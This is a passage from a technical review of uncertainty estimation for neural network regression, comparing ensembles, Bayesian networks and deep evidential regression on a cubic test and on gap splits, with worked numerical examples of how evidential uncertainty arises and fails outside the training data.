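- a single mean-variance network
- the same with adversarial training, which adds slightly altered inputs that raise the loss
- an ensemble of five networks

They favoured the ensemble and also concluded that learning the variance gave better uncertainty estimates than the spread of the squared-error networks. They gave no coverage or NLL for these plots. The comparison also somewhat favours the learned variance, because the mean-variance band includes the noise, while the squared-error band shows only disagreement between networks.

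Small ensembles add a further error because they underestimate the spread of predictions on average. If the members' predictions follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation of five of them, computed by dividing by five, averages about 84% of the true standard deviation. For three members, dividing by three, it averages about 72%.

The formula used to turn disagreement into a score also matters. Fishkov and colleagues derived epistemic measures for regression ensembles from several scoring rules. The measure based on squared error is twice the variance of the predicted means. The one based on the logarithmic score, which corresponds to the NLL, divides the squared differences between means by the predicted variances. If two members predict values 10 apart, the logarithmic measure is 2.8 when both give a variance of 9 and 25 when both give a variance of 1. No data constrain the predicted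 variances outside the training range, so this measure can rise or fall there even if the predicted means stay equally far apart.

probly's *Transformation Comparison* (2026), a second notebook from that library, runs several of these methods on one cubic dataset with 256 training examples and a noise variance of 3. The notebook adds the known noise variance to the epistemic variance of every method except the evidential one, and evaluates on 400 evenly spaced inputs from −6 to 6. DropConnect in the table below is a variant of dropout that switches off connections instead of units.

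| Method | Root mean squared error, −6 to 6 | NLL inside the range | NLL outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 3 | 54.5 | 2.98 | 6.67 |
| Evidential | 80.0 | 4.89 | 11.6 |
| Dropout | 66.9 | 40.2 | 322 |
| DropConnect | 66.5 | 37.1 | 437 |
| Bayesian | 65.4 | 37.1 | 1,430 |

The ensemble clearly scored best of these networks, but none of them learned the cubic. Each network has only two hidden units, with x and x² as its inputs. A model that always predicts zero would have an error of about 82 on this grid, and a straight line fitted to the training range would have about 53, slightly better than the ensemble. A perfect model would have an NLL of 1.97 inside the range. The scores for dropout and the Bayesian network therefore come mostly from overconfidence in a bad fit, which was already present inside the training range. The Bayesian network also trained without the loss term for its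 prior, so it was hardly Bayesian.

The notebook's developers say that it is not a benchmark, and its numbers come from a single seed. But it does show how strongly the NLL outside the training range depends on the choice of predictive distribution. The evidential network scores 11.6 with its own heavy-tailed distribution and 613 with a normal distribution of the same variance.

### Bayesian neural networks

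Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the near-exact reference method in the original cubic test, draws many plausible sets of weights for a Bayesian neural network. With ReLU units, each draw gives a network whose output becomes a straight line far enough outside the training range, so the tangent argument applies to HMC too. The prior determines how widely these lines spread, because the data provide little information about it.

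Priors that look harmless can imply very large uncertainty. Foong, Burt and colleagues give the example of a network with four hidden layers of 50 units and a standard normal prior on every weight. Under this prior alone, the standard deviation of the network's output at the origin is about 1,000, far too large for data scaled to a standard deviation of 1. They recommend dividing the prior variance of each weight by the number of inputs to its layer, which keeps the output at a moderate scale as the layers get wider. A band that widens sharply outside the training range may therefore reflect a prior that implies implausible functions.

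HMC is too slow for large networks, so most Bayesian networks use variational inference, which searches a simple family of distributions over the weights for the one closest to the exact posterior. The usual choice, the mean-field approximation, gives each weight its own independent normal distribution.

The four-method comparison by Haußmann and colleagues included a mean-field Bayesian network. Besides coverage, the researchers checked the pulls, which are the errors divided by the standard deviations the model reported for them. Inside the training range, the pulls had the expected spread of about 1. When the researchers included points from outside that range, the distribution became broader and distorted for every method, which means the errors had become too large for the reported uncertainties.

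### The gap between two clusters

The mean-field approximation has a more specific weakness between clusters of data. For a network with one hidden ReLU layer, Foong, Burt and colleagues proved limits on the variance that hold for any training procedure and any prior. With Monte Carlo dropout on the hidden units, the variance is a convex function of the input, so between two points it cannot exceed the larger of the variances at those points. This is because each squared contribution in the dropout formula above is zero up to the unit's kink and a parabola after it, and a sum of such curves cannot form a hump. For mean-field networks, if an input lies between two points on opposite sides of the origin and is closer to the origin than either, its variance is at most the sum of the variances at those points.

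Suppose the model's variance is 0.01 at both x = −1 and x = 1. At x = 0, the variance can be at most 0.01 with dropout and 0.02 with the mean-field network. The standard deviation can therefore rise from 0.1 to at most about 0.14, however much the function varies between the two points.

The limits come from the approximation, not the network. On data in two separate clusters, HMC gave clearly higher uncertainty between the clusters, as did exact inference for an infinitely wide network, which is a Gaussian process. Mean-field inference and dropout gave no higher uncertainty there than at the clusters.

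Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, explain why independent weights cause this. If a network with two ReLU units has to pass through two distant data points, its kinks could lie anywhere between them, and the uncertainty in the gap should reflect that freedom. But when one weight changes to move a kink, other weights have to change too, or the line no longer passes through the second point. A distribution that treats the weights as independent can't represent these joint changes, so it either fits the data badly or gives almost no uncertainty, and in practice usually the latter.

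Foong, Burt and colleagues proved that this limit disappears with two or more hidden layers, where both approximations can produce any continuous variance function. But when they trained deeper networks in the normal way, the standard deviations between the clusters were still often about ten times too small. When they started from weights that gave the right uncertainty in the gap, training removed it, so the training objective is at least part of the cause.

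To check whether this matters on real data, Foong, Li and colleagues built "gap splits" from nine standard regression datasets. They made one split per input variable by sorting the examples by that variable, holding out the middle third for testing and training on the rest. The usual random splits test a model only on inputs like those it was trained on.

The table gives the average NLL on three of the datasets for networks with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units. These are the reported log-likelihoods with their signs reversed, so lower is better.

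| Method | Energy, random | Energy, gap | Naval, random | Naval, gap | Power, random | Power, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, constant noise | 1.12 | 104.5 | −5.48 | 260.3 | 2.85 | 2.89 |
| Mean-field | 0.82 | 100.2 | −5.79 | 385.3 | 2.86 | 2.88 |
| Full covariance | 1.76 | 9.2 | −3.37 | −2.18 | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| Linearised Laplace | 0.82 | 6.5 | −6.40 | 15.7 | 2.83 | 2.89 |

On power, the gap hardly matters because the middle third of the data is similar enough to the rest. On energy and naval, the mean-field network fails about as badly as a single network with no epistemic uncertainty. A penalty of 260 on naval means that the errors were typically about 23 times the model's predicted standard deviation. With ReLU units, the mean-field network's score on the naval gap splits was 1,962. The averages for energy are uncertain, with standard errors of about 60 for both the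 single network and the mean-field network, because a few splits account for most of the penalty.

Full-covariance inference lets the weights vary together, which takes far more computation. Linearised Laplace, which the researchers favour, trains one network as usual and measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from the solution. It then treats the network's output as a linear function of the weights near that solution, which gives the variance in one formula. It had the best balance of scores and avoided the worst failures, although its naval score still went from −6.40 to 15.7. The computation grows with the cube of the number of weights, so in this form the method suits only small networks. The comparison did not include ensembles or dropout.

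A lack of uncertainty in gaps can also lead to poor choices about which data to collect. Foong, Burt and colleagues started with five examples from the naval dataset, which has 14 inputs, and repeatedly added the example with the highest predicted variance until they had added 50. For the infinitely wide network with exact inference, this method gave a test error of 0.04, against 0.12 for random choice. For the mean-field network with one hidden layer, it gave 0.94, against 0.15 for random choice. Always predicting the average would give about 1. With the mean-field network, the method kept selecting examples far from the centre of the data and missed whole clusters near it. The dropout network also did worse with this method than with random choice, at 0.69 against 0.22.

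### Inputs that drive predictions towards a constant

The straight-line behaviour appears as inputs move further from the origin. Photographs and texts usually become unusual in another way. A blurred photograph, for example, has pixel values in the same range as a sharp one but in a different pattern.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight image and text datasets, most of them classification tasks. They measured how unusual each test set was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more unusual the inputs were, the closer the predictions came to a constant, roughly the one that minimizes the training loss when the input is ignored. For a network trained on squared error, this constant is the mean of the training outcomes. For a mean-variance network, it also includes their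 variance.

Kang and colleagues traced the pattern to the size of the signals inside the network. Training tunes each layer's weights to features of the training data. Unusual inputs match those features less well, so their signals shrink from layer to layer until the output depends mainly on the bias terms, the constants each layer adds regardless of the input.

This behaviour helps a mean-variance network, whose predicted variance rises towards the overall variance of the outcomes. On the cubic test, it would predict 0 with a standard deviation of about 24, which is sensible for a model that has no information about x.

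Kang and colleagues did not study ensembles, but if every member drifts towards the same average as inputs move further from the training data, the variance of the members' predictions should shrink. Five networks that estimate age from faces might differ by several years on an ordinary photograph and all predict about the average age on one blurred beyond recognition. The ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty would then be lowest on the inputs where it should be highest. If the members also predict variances, the total predicted uncertainty could still rise, but the increase would be counted as aleatoric.

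The drift towards a constant has known exceptions. Kang and colleagues' networks for estimating age drifted this way when the researchers blurred the faces, but not when they added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. The signals inside the network grew, and the predicted ages rose with the noise. The researchers suspect the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Several networks trained on the same faces could well learn the same shortcut, and they would then agree on an age that is too high.

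## How evidential regression produces its uncertainty

An ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement between its networks, and a single mean-variance network gives no such estimate. Amini and colleagues wanted both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from one network. For each input, their network outputs four numbers that describe a distribution over the possible means and variances of the target. The spread of that distribution replaces the disagreement between ensemble members as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

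### Four outputs for each input

Like a mean-variance network, evidential regression assumes that the outcome y follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², but it treats μ and σ² as unknown. They follow a distribution of their own, the normal-inverse-gamma:

σ² ~ Γ⁻¹(α, β)

μ ~ N(γ, σ²/ν)

y ~ N(μ, σ²)

The inverse-gamma distribution Γ⁻¹ covers only positive numbers, so it suits a variance. A larger β shifts it towards higher variances, and a larger α makes it narrower. The mean μ is centred on γ and stays closer to it when ν is larger. Drawing one σ² and then one μ gives a normal distribution for y, much like one member of an ensemble. In practice no sampling is needed, because the averages over all possible draws have simple formulas.

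The last layer of the network has four units, with raw outputs z₁ to z₄, which Meinert and colleagues convert as follows:

γ = z₁, ν = softplus(z₂), α = softplus(z₃) + 1, β = softplus(z₄)

Softplus keeps ν and β positive. The extra 1 keeps α above 1, since the average of σ² is infinite otherwise. The prediction and the two uncertainties are then

- prediction: γ
- aleatoric variance: E[σ²] = β / (α − 1)
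- epistemic variance: Var[μ] = β / (ν(α − 1))

For a given σ², the mean has variance σ²/ν. The average of σ² is the aleatoric uncertainty, β/(α − 1), so the epistemic uncertainty is β/(ν(α − 1)).

Suppose that at x = 2 on the cubic test the raw outputs are 8, 1.85, 1.85 and 18. Then γ = 8, ν = 2, α = 3 and β = 18. The prediction is 8, which is correct. The aleatoric variance is 18/2 = 9, a standard deviation of 3, and the epistemic variance is 9/2 = 4.5, a standard deviation of 2.1. The two variances add up to 13.5. *Trust It or Not* (2026), which applies evidential regression to 3D reconstruction, uses the formula β(1 + ν)/(ν(α − 1)), which gives the same total.

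Papers don't always label these quantities consistently. *Probabilistic Dating of Historical Manuscripts via Evidential Deep Regression* (2026) presents β/(ν(α − 1)) as the total predictive variance, but this expression is only the epistemic part. In the example, the epistemic part is 4.5 and the total is 13.5.

Changing one output at a time shows what each does:

| ν | α | β | Aleatoric standard deviation | Epistemic standard deviation |
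|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 18 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 3 | 18 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.025 | 3 | 18 | 3.0 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 18 | 13.4 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 72 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Changing ν affects only the epistemic uncertainty, while changing α or β affects both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. In the third row, the epistemic standard deviation is 19. This is about the value needed for a band of ±3 standard deviations to reach x³ at x = 6 when the prediction follows the tangent from x = 4. If the noise estimate stays at 3, ν has to fall from 2 to 0.025 to produce this standard deviation.

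### Evidence as virtual observations

Amini and colleagues call ν and α evidence because in ordinary Bayesian statistics they reflect the number of observations. If a statistician with no prior knowledge measures one quantity n times, the resulting normal-inverse-gamma distribution has ν = n, α = n/2 and β equal to half the sum of squared deviations from the average.

With 10 measurements and a sum of squared deviations of 90, ν is 10, α is 5 and β is 45. The aleatoric variance is 11.25 and the epistemic variance is 1.125. With 20 measurements and a sum of 180, the variances are 10 and 0.5. Doubling the data leaves the noise estimate nearly unchanged and more than halves the uncertainty about the mean, as expected from the definitions of the two kinds of uncertainty.

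Amini and colleagues interpret the network's outputs in the same way, as ν "virtual observations" of the mean and α of the variance. They define the total evidence as

Φ = 2ν + α

Meinert and Lavin (2021), in *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression*, derived that the variance is estimated from 2α virtual observations, which agrees with the statistician's α = n/2. They proposed replacing Φ = 2ν + α with Φ = ν + 2α. In the example at x = 2, the original gives 7 and the replacement 8, but if ν rises to 20, they give 43 and 26. In response to a reviewer, Amini and colleagues argued that averaging the counts instead of adding them would only rescale Φ, which changing the weight λ in the loss could offset. This holds for a constant factor, but no value of λ turns 2ν + α into ν + 2α. The original penalizes ν, the output that controls epistemic uncertainty, more heavily relative to α. Most later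 work has kept the original, including a 2026 review by Haußmann and colleagues.

The virtual observations are only an interpretation of the network's ν. The statistician's ν rises by exactly 1 with each measurement, but the network computes ν using weights that training adjusts to lower a loss. An output of ν = 2 at x = 2 therefore doesn't mean that two training examples lie nearby, and the network could output the same value at an input with none nearby. Whether ν is low where data are scarce depends on the loss.

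### Fitting the outcomes

The network never sees the true μ and σ², only one outcome y for each training input. Its loss therefore uses the probability of y averaged over every μ and σ² that the four outputs allow. This takes two steps:

1. Averaging over μ adds the uncertainty about the mean to the noise. For a given σ², y is normal around γ with variance σ² + σ²/ν.
2. Averaging over σ² mixes normal distributions of different widths. The result is a Student-t distribution, which is bell-shaped but has heavier tails than a normal one.

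The Student-t distribution is centred on γ, has 2α degrees of freedom, and has a squared scale of β(1 + ν)/(να). Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails. The first part of the loss is the negative log-likelihood of y under this distribution. With Ω = 2β(1 + ν) and the gamma function Γ, which extends the factorial to fractions, it is

L_NLL = ½ ln(π/ν) − α ln Ω + (α + ½) ln(ν(y − γ)² + Ω) + ln(Γ(α) / Γ(α + ½))

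In the example, the Student-t distribution has 6 degrees of freedom and a scale of 3, and Ω is 108. If the observed outcome is 11, the prediction is off by 3 and the loss is 2.60. If the outcome is 20, the prediction is off by 12 and the loss is 6.61. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 would give a loss of 10.02 for the second outcome, so the Student-t's heavy tails reduce the loss from a large error.

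A low L_NLL means that the Student-t distribution fits the outcomes. This distribution has only three parameters (centre, scale and degrees of freedom), but the network has four outputs. Meinert and colleagues later argued that the loss therefore can't determine ν.

### Penalising evidence for wrong predictions

The second part of the loss is the evidence regulariser:

L_R = |y − γ| (2ν + α)

The total loss for one example is L_NLL + λ L_R, where λ is a small weight that the developer chooses. For the outcome of 11 in the example, L_R is 3 × 7 = 21. With λ = 0.01, this penalty adds 0.21 to the loss, for a total of 2.81. For the outcome of 20, it adds 0.84. Training can lower the penalty by improving the prediction or by lowering ν and α. Each unit of ν adds twice as much to the penalty as a unit of α.

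Amini and colleagues chose this formula because the method used earlier in evidential classification did not work for regression. That method pulls misleading evidence towards a distribution that gives no information, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The equivalent distribution in regression would be a normal-inverse-gamma with ν = 0 and α = 0, but the KL divergence from it is undefined. They also tried a reference distribution with a tiny amount of evidence, but the result depended so strongly on the amount chosen that no value of λ had the desired effect.

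*Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes* (2026) replaces the original penalty with one based on the KL divergence between the network's predicted distribution and a reference distribution. The reference has the network's own γ and ν, an α of 1 and a β chosen for the task. Because γ and ν are the same in both distributions, the divergence depends only on α and β, so it does not itself push ν down. The paper cites earlier work on networks trained to obey physical equations, in which a penalty of this kind did better than the original.

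One weakness visible in the original penalty's formula is that it applies to every error, including errors that are pure noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3, a network that has learned x³ perfectly still misses outcomes by 2.4 on average, so the penalty keeps pushing its evidence down. When a reviewer objected that the method confuses noise with missing knowledge, Amini and colleagues ran the experiment with a noisier centre to show that it can separate them. But for that experiment they replaced the absolute error in the penalty with the standard score, which measures errors relative to the expected noise, so their answer to the objection relies on a modified loss.

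The opposite problem arises when a network overfits its training data until the errors vanish. Malinin, Chervontsev and colleagues pointed out in *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) that the penalty on evidence then disappears, so the network can become overconfident. They also warned that evidence may come to depend on the size of the target. If a network makes larger errors on larger values, as often happens, it learns to output less evidence for large predictions, even when the inputs are familiar.

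### One pass and no unfamiliar examples

The method's main attraction is that it needs little computation. With three hidden layers of 100 units, an evidential network for the cubic test has 20,804 weights and biases, only 303 more than a plain network. Five mean-variance networks of the same size have 103,010, and each needs its own training run. In Amini and colleagues' timings on nine small datasets, an evidential prediction took 0.8 to 1.2 milliseconds, compared with 2.9 to 3.8 for five dropout passes or five ensemble members run in parallel.

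Training also requires no OOD examples, which is useful because developers often can't say in advance what unfamiliar inputs will look like. But this means the loss has no term for inputs outside the training data. Its penalty only lowers evidence at training inputs where the prediction is wrong.

With ReLU units, the raw output for ν continues as a straight line beyond the last kink, like every other output. Suppose this raw output is 1.85 at x = 4, and α and β stay as in the example. If the raw output falls by 2 per unit of x, ν is 0.11 at x = 6 and the epistemic standard deviation is 9.0. If it rises by 2 per unit, ν is 5.9 at x = 6 and the standard deviation is 1.2, which is lower than at the edge of the data.

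This concern came up before publication. NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020), which summarizes the reviews from the conference that accepted the paper, praised the method's simplicity and how little computation it needs at prediction time, but said the theoretical justification could be better. One reviewer asked whether the uncertainty estimates would still be reliable after much longer training. Amini and colleagues agreed that they could not guarantee high epistemic uncertainty far from the training data, and that their penalty detects evidence for a wrong value, not a lack of evidence. They relied on experiments to argue that uncertainty does rise on unfamiliar inputs.

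### Results on the cubic test

In the main cubic experiment, Amini and colleagues compared four models by eye:

- a mean-variance network, as the reference for aleatoric uncertainty
- an ensemble of five networks, as the reference for epistemic uncertainty
- an evidential network without the regulariser
- an evidential network with the regulariser and λ = 0.01

Inside the training range, the mean-variance network and both evidential networks captured the noise. Outside it, their aleatoric estimates varied much more, as the researchers had expected. The regularised evidential network used a single forward pass to produce an epistemic band that was narrow inside the range and wider outside it.

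The plots give no figures for coverage or likelihood outside the training range. Their vertical axis cuts off the true curve at about x = 5.3, so readers can't check whether the uncertainty band reaches the curve beyond that point.

An evidential network predicts no better outside its training range than other networks, because its predicted mean, γ, is an ordinary network output. In probly's evidential regression notebook, a network trained on 500 examples has a mean squared error of 288 on 250 test inputs between −6 and 6. A network that fit the curve perfectly between −4 and 4 and followed the tangents beyond that would have an expected error of about 208, including the noise. The notebook plots the predictions but not the uncertainty.

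The paper's supplement has a more informative experiment, in which Amini and colleagues trained the same model with different values of λ. As they lowered λ, the epistemic uncertainty outside the training range decayed to zero. Raising it inflated that uncertainty, while the aleatoric estimate stayed constant. They judged λ = 0.01 a good choice for this problem.

The widening band therefore came from the penalty, not from the Student-t likelihood alone, and its width depended on λ, which the developer sets. On the cubic test, a developer can look beyond ±4 and pick a λ that gives a sensible band. This isn't possible on a real problem without OOD examples, and test data from the training range may give little guidance. Although the network trains without OOD examples, choosing λ well may still require them. Amini and colleagues named the tuning of λ as one of the method's main limitations.

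The right value also changes from task to task. They used 0.1 for estimating depth from photographs, and *Probabilistic Dating of Historical Manuscripts via Evidential Deep Regression* uses the same value. The rest of the method has changed little in six years. *Deep Evidential Regression for Sparse Forest Height Estimation from Multimodal Satellite Imagery* (2026) uses a mask to adapt the original loss to images in which only some pixels have a measured height. Haußmann and colleagues give the same loss and read-outs but warn that the epistemic part does not always behave like the variance from Bayesian inference and may not vanish even with unlimited data.

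Amini and colleagues also tested the method on nine standard regression datasets with 20 random splits each and compared it with the published scores of dropout and ensembles. The evidential network had the best negative log-likelihood on seven datasets and was within the margin of error on the other two. Its predictions were somewhat less accurate than dropout's on several datasets. On the concrete dataset, for example, its root mean squared error was 5.85, against 5.23 for dropout. Because the splits were random, these scores do not measure how good the uncertainty estimates are outside the training data.

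### Showing the network unfamiliar inputs

Malinin and colleagues developed a closely related model, the regression prior network, but trained it explicitly to be uncertain on OOD inputs. It outputs a normal-Wishart distribution, which extends the normal-inverse-gamma to multidimensional targets. The training data include both ordinary examples and OOD inputs, with a different loss for each.

Each ordinary training example is given a target distribution. The target starts as a prior with almost no evidence, centred on the average of all training outcomes, and is updated as if the example's outcome had been observed B times, where B is a large, preset number. For an out-of-distribution input, B is zero, so the target is the prior itself. Training reduces the KL divergence between the network's output and these targets.

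With the suggested evidence of 0.01, the prior's predictive distribution is very wide, with a scale about ten times the standard deviation of the training outcomes. On the cubic test, it would be centred on 0 with a scale of about 243, which easily covers the true value of 216 at x = 6. A network that learned this target would achieve both relative and absolute flagging at the OOD inputs it trained on.

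Malinin and colleagues demonstrated the method on a noisy sine wave with a slight upward slope. The ordinary training inputs ran from −10 to 10, and the OOD training inputs lay between 20 and 25 on either side. Epistemic uncertainty was low inside the ordinary range and high outside it, as in an ensemble of ten networks. This is less surprising than the same result for evidential regression, because the network was trained to give high uncertainty from 20 outwards. Only the inputs between 10 and 20 on either side tested it on a region it had not seen in training.

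Choosing the OOD inputs is the hard part. For tabular data, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to the inputs and drew OOD examples from it with three times the covariance. They then tested whether the network's uncertainty could be used to detect rows from unrelated datasets. The network usually did worse than an ensemble, although it did best on the largest dataset, possibly because the generated examples suited that dataset. For photographs, they found it difficult even to define what should count as OOD.

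Inside the training range, the loss is lowest when the evidence for the mean equals B plus the prior's 0.01, whether the dataset has a hundred examples or a million. So the epistemic uncertainty there reflects the setting B, not how much the network has learned. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) criticises the uncertainty estimates of several objectives, including this one, but its analysis does not cover the loss of Amini and colleagues.

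Malinin and colleagues also proposed a version that needs no OOD examples. A developer first trains an ensemble, then trains a single network to output the normal-Wishart distribution that best fits the members' means and variances at each training input. The developer still has to train several networks, but each prediction needs only one pass. On the sine wave, the single network reproduced the ensemble's pattern of uncertainty, including the rise outside the training range, though its estimates were consistently larger. The researchers attribute the excess to a poor fit, since the predictions of a diverse ensemble do not follow a normal-Wishart distribution.

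## Why evidential uncertainty rises outside the data, and attempts to repair it

The loss of Amini and colleagues has no term for inputs outside the training range, yet on the cubic test their network's epistemic uncertainty rises there. Meinert and colleagues investigated why and found that the data do not determine ν, the output that splits the total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Its value depends mostly on how training went, and outside the training range the network extrapolates it.

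### Four outputs, three quantities

The Student-t distribution that the network fits depends on γ, α and the squared scale

s² = β(1 + ν) / (να)

The outputs ν and β affect the likelihood only through s². If ν changes, β can change with it so that s² stays the same, and the Student-t distribution is then exactly what it was before. The two uncertainties do change, however. For α = 2 and s² = 9 they are

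- aleatoric variance: 18ν / (1 + ν)
- epistemic variance: 18 / (1 + ν)

| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Likelihood loss for an error of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.178 | 0.178 | 17.8 | 2.64 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2.64 |
| 100 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 0.178 | 2.64 |

The loss is also the same in all three rows for any other error, so no amount of data can distinguish the rows. The data determine the total variance, which is 18 in each row, but not how it divides into reducible and irreducible parts. A laboratory choosing which inputs to measure would therefore pick this one if ν were 0.01, because almost all the uncertainty would look reducible, and avoid it if ν were 100.

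The evidence regulariser, λ|y − γ|(2ν + α), depends on ν, so it could in principle determine ν. But it doesn't contain β, so the network can lower ν to reduce the penalty and adjust β to keep the likelihood unchanged. With λ = 0.01 and an average error of 2.4, the penalty is 4.8 for ν = 100, 0.096 for ν = 1 and 0.048 for ν = 0.01. It keeps falling as ν approaches zero, where the aleatoric variance disappears and the epistemic variance accounts for the entire variance of 18.

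Meinert and Lavin had already described this minimum in 2021. It lies at ν = 0 for any number of training examples, as long as the predictions have some error. This is one way the epistemic part can fail to vanish with unlimited data, a problem Haußmann and colleagues warn about. If the errors are exactly zero, the penalty is also zero and ν is again undetermined.

Even α, which the likelihood does determine, is hard to estimate because it shapes the tails of the distribution, where few observations fall. When Meinert and Lavin drew samples from Student-t distributions with known parameters and fitted each sample size 200 times, the estimated width and degrees of freedom were biased for small samples. Estimation is harder for a network, because it usually sees only one outcome for each input and can pool information only by giving similar outputs to neighbouring inputs.

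### How training sets the value of ν

Meinert and Lavin point out that the minimum at ν = 0 is numerically unstable and that optimisers fail to converge to it. The value ν settles at depends on the path training takes. Meinert and colleagues tracked this path in their 50 networks trained on the cubic, with λ = 0.01.

For each training example, the penalty pushes ν down with a gradient of 2λ|y − γ|, which is proportional to the prediction error. If a network's initial predictions are near zero, its error is about 64 at x = 4 and about 1 at x = 1, so the push on ν is about 64 times as strong at the edge. The push weakens as the predictions improve. Meinert and colleagues found that the errors in the first epochs largely determined how small ν eventually became.

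The softplus function that keeps ν positive further slows its later changes. When the raw output is 0, ν is 0.69, and an error of 64 gives a gradient of 0.64 on the raw output. When ν has dropped to 0.03 and the average error is 2.4, the gradient is about 0.0014, some 450 times smaller, so ν keeps falling, but slowly.

In the early epochs, the likelihood also lowers ν, because a smaller ν widens the distribution and improves the fit while errors are larger than s. This stops once s matches the typical error, about 3 on this data. After that, the network can only move along what Meinert and colleagues call a valley in the loss, where s stays at about 3 and the evidence slowly decreases.

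The interplay between ν, β and α is essential to evidential regression. When Meinert and colleagues added the same kind of penalty to a likelihood that did not contain ν, ν fell to zero, within machine precision, even for very small λ. Evidential regression works because the optimiser is slow to reach the minimum of the loss. The other outputs have to change along with ν, which delays its fall long enough for differences between inputs to survive.

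The resulting epistemic estimate was large outside the training range, as Amini and colleagues had found. Inside the range, the width s was close to the true noise of 3. But the aleatoric standard deviation, which should have been 3 everywhere, peaked at only about 0.7.

The rest of the noise appeared as epistemic uncertainty. Meinert and colleagues report that α settled near 2. If s is 3, an aleatoric standard deviation of 0.7 then requires ν to be about 0.03, which gives an epistemic standard deviation of 4.2. If the fitted curve has ten effective parameters, the usual regression formula puts the uncertainty of its mean at roughly 3 × √(10/1000), or 0.3. The network's epistemic uncertainty was thus more than ten times too large in the middle of 1,000 training examples.

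Meinert and colleagues conclude that the epistemic estimate is a proxy for how quickly the network learned each point. Slow learning and missing knowledge often go together, so the proxy can be useful. The size of the estimate has no statistical meaning, however, and only differences between inputs can be informative.

### A pulse inside the data

If the score tracks the difficulty of learning, it should also rise inside the training range wherever the function is hard to fit. Meinert and colleagues tested this with a target that is 1 in a pulse 0.005 wide around x = 0.5 and 0 elsewhere. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 to the left of 0.5 and 0.1 to the right. They trained the same small network on 1,000 points for 600 epochs.

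The pulse is too narrow for the network to reproduce. If the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, about five of the 1,000 fall inside it. The resulting error is epistemic in the sense that a more flexible model could remove it. A good score should therefore rise around x = 0.5 and be equally low on both sides.

With the original penalty, the score was lopsided because the epistemic estimate included some of the noise on the right. The push on ν is calculated from the raw error, so noise that is ten times larger pushes ν down ten times as hard. The modified loss that Amini and colleagues used for uneven noise avoids this problem, but their standard loss does not.

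The pulse shows that the score can mark a region the network fits badly. Errors on training examples drive ν down there, but beyond the training range there are no examples to produce such errors.

### Beyond the last training example

Beyond the last kink of a ReLU network, the raw output for ν is a straight line, and no term of the loss corrects it. Meinert and Lavin objected to the cubic test for this reason in 2021, writing that the network "has no chance to identify an increasing epistemic uncertainty" outside its data.

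The following figures are calculated from the architecture alone, not measured in an experiment. Suppose the raw output is −2 at x = 4, the edge of the data. Then ν is 0.127, and the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric variance, 1/ν, is 7.9. The table shows how this ratio changes if the raw output falls or rises by 1 for each unit of x.

| x | 1/ν if the raw output falls | 1/ν if the raw output rises |
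|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 20.6 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 55 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2,981 | 0.25 |

If the aleatoric variance stays at 9, the epistemic standard deviation at x = 6 is 22 in the falling case and 3.6 in the rising one. For a band of ±3 standard deviations around the tangent to reach the true curve there, the standard deviation must be about 19. So the network in the falling case would pass the cubic test and the one in the rising case would fail it, although both could fit the training data equally well.

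The falling case also explains how evidential regression can produce such wide bands. For very negative raw outputs, softplus is close to the exponential function, so each unit drop in the raw output multiplies 1/ν by about 2.7 and the standard deviation by about 1.6. A band that grows exponentially will eventually cover any polynomial, whether or not the network has learned anything about it. The band from an ensemble of ReLU networks can only widen linearly.

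On the cubic, the raw output slopes down towards the edges of the data because the early errors are largest near x = −4 and x = 4, so training pushes ν down hardest there. A line that slopes down towards the edge usually continues down beyond it. By the same reasoning, if a target is hardest to learn in the middle of its range, training would push ν down there, and the raw output would tend to rise towards the edges and beyond.

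The other outputs extrapolate too. If α approaches 1 outside the data, both variances grow without limit, and if β falls, both shrink. The total band can therefore widen or narrow for reasons unrelated to ν, so finding out why it widened requires plotting all four outputs.

### Reading the outputs differently

Meinert and colleagues proposed new definitions for the two uncertainties that use only the parts that behaved sensibly:

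- aleatoric standard deviation: s, the width of the Student-t distribution
- epistemic score: 1/√ν

In the example with α = 2 and s² = 9, the new aleatoric estimate is 3 for every value of ν, which is the correct noise. The epistemic score is 10, 1 and 0.1 for ν = 0.01, 1 and 100. This score is a ratio without units, so it is not directly the width of a band around the prediction. It also still depends on ν, which the data do not determine.

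When they applied these definitions to the 50 cubic networks, much of the structure in the epistemic estimate moved into the aleatoric one, including the plateau between −4 and 4. *DeepUQ* (2024), a comparison of methods on simulated data with known noise, also uses a modified definition of aleatoric uncertainty. Anyone comparing published aleatoric values therefore has to check which definition each paper used.

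They then changed the loss. One version divides the error in the penalty by s, so that the large errors expected in noisy regions no longer lower ν more than small errors elsewhere. As they had expected, this made no significant difference on the cubic, because the noise there is the same everywhere.

Another version drops α and replaces the Student-t distribution with a normal one of variance σ² = β/ν:

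L′ = ln σ² + (1 + λν)(y − γ)² / σ²

On the pulse, L′ gave a better aleatoric estimate and a roughly symmetric epistemic score. On the cubic, with λ = 2, the average over 50 networks looked much as before, but results varied considerably more between random seeds. Meinert and colleagues think the extra parameter α had been stabilising training, and that the original Student-t version is the better choice for most applications, despite its small bias.

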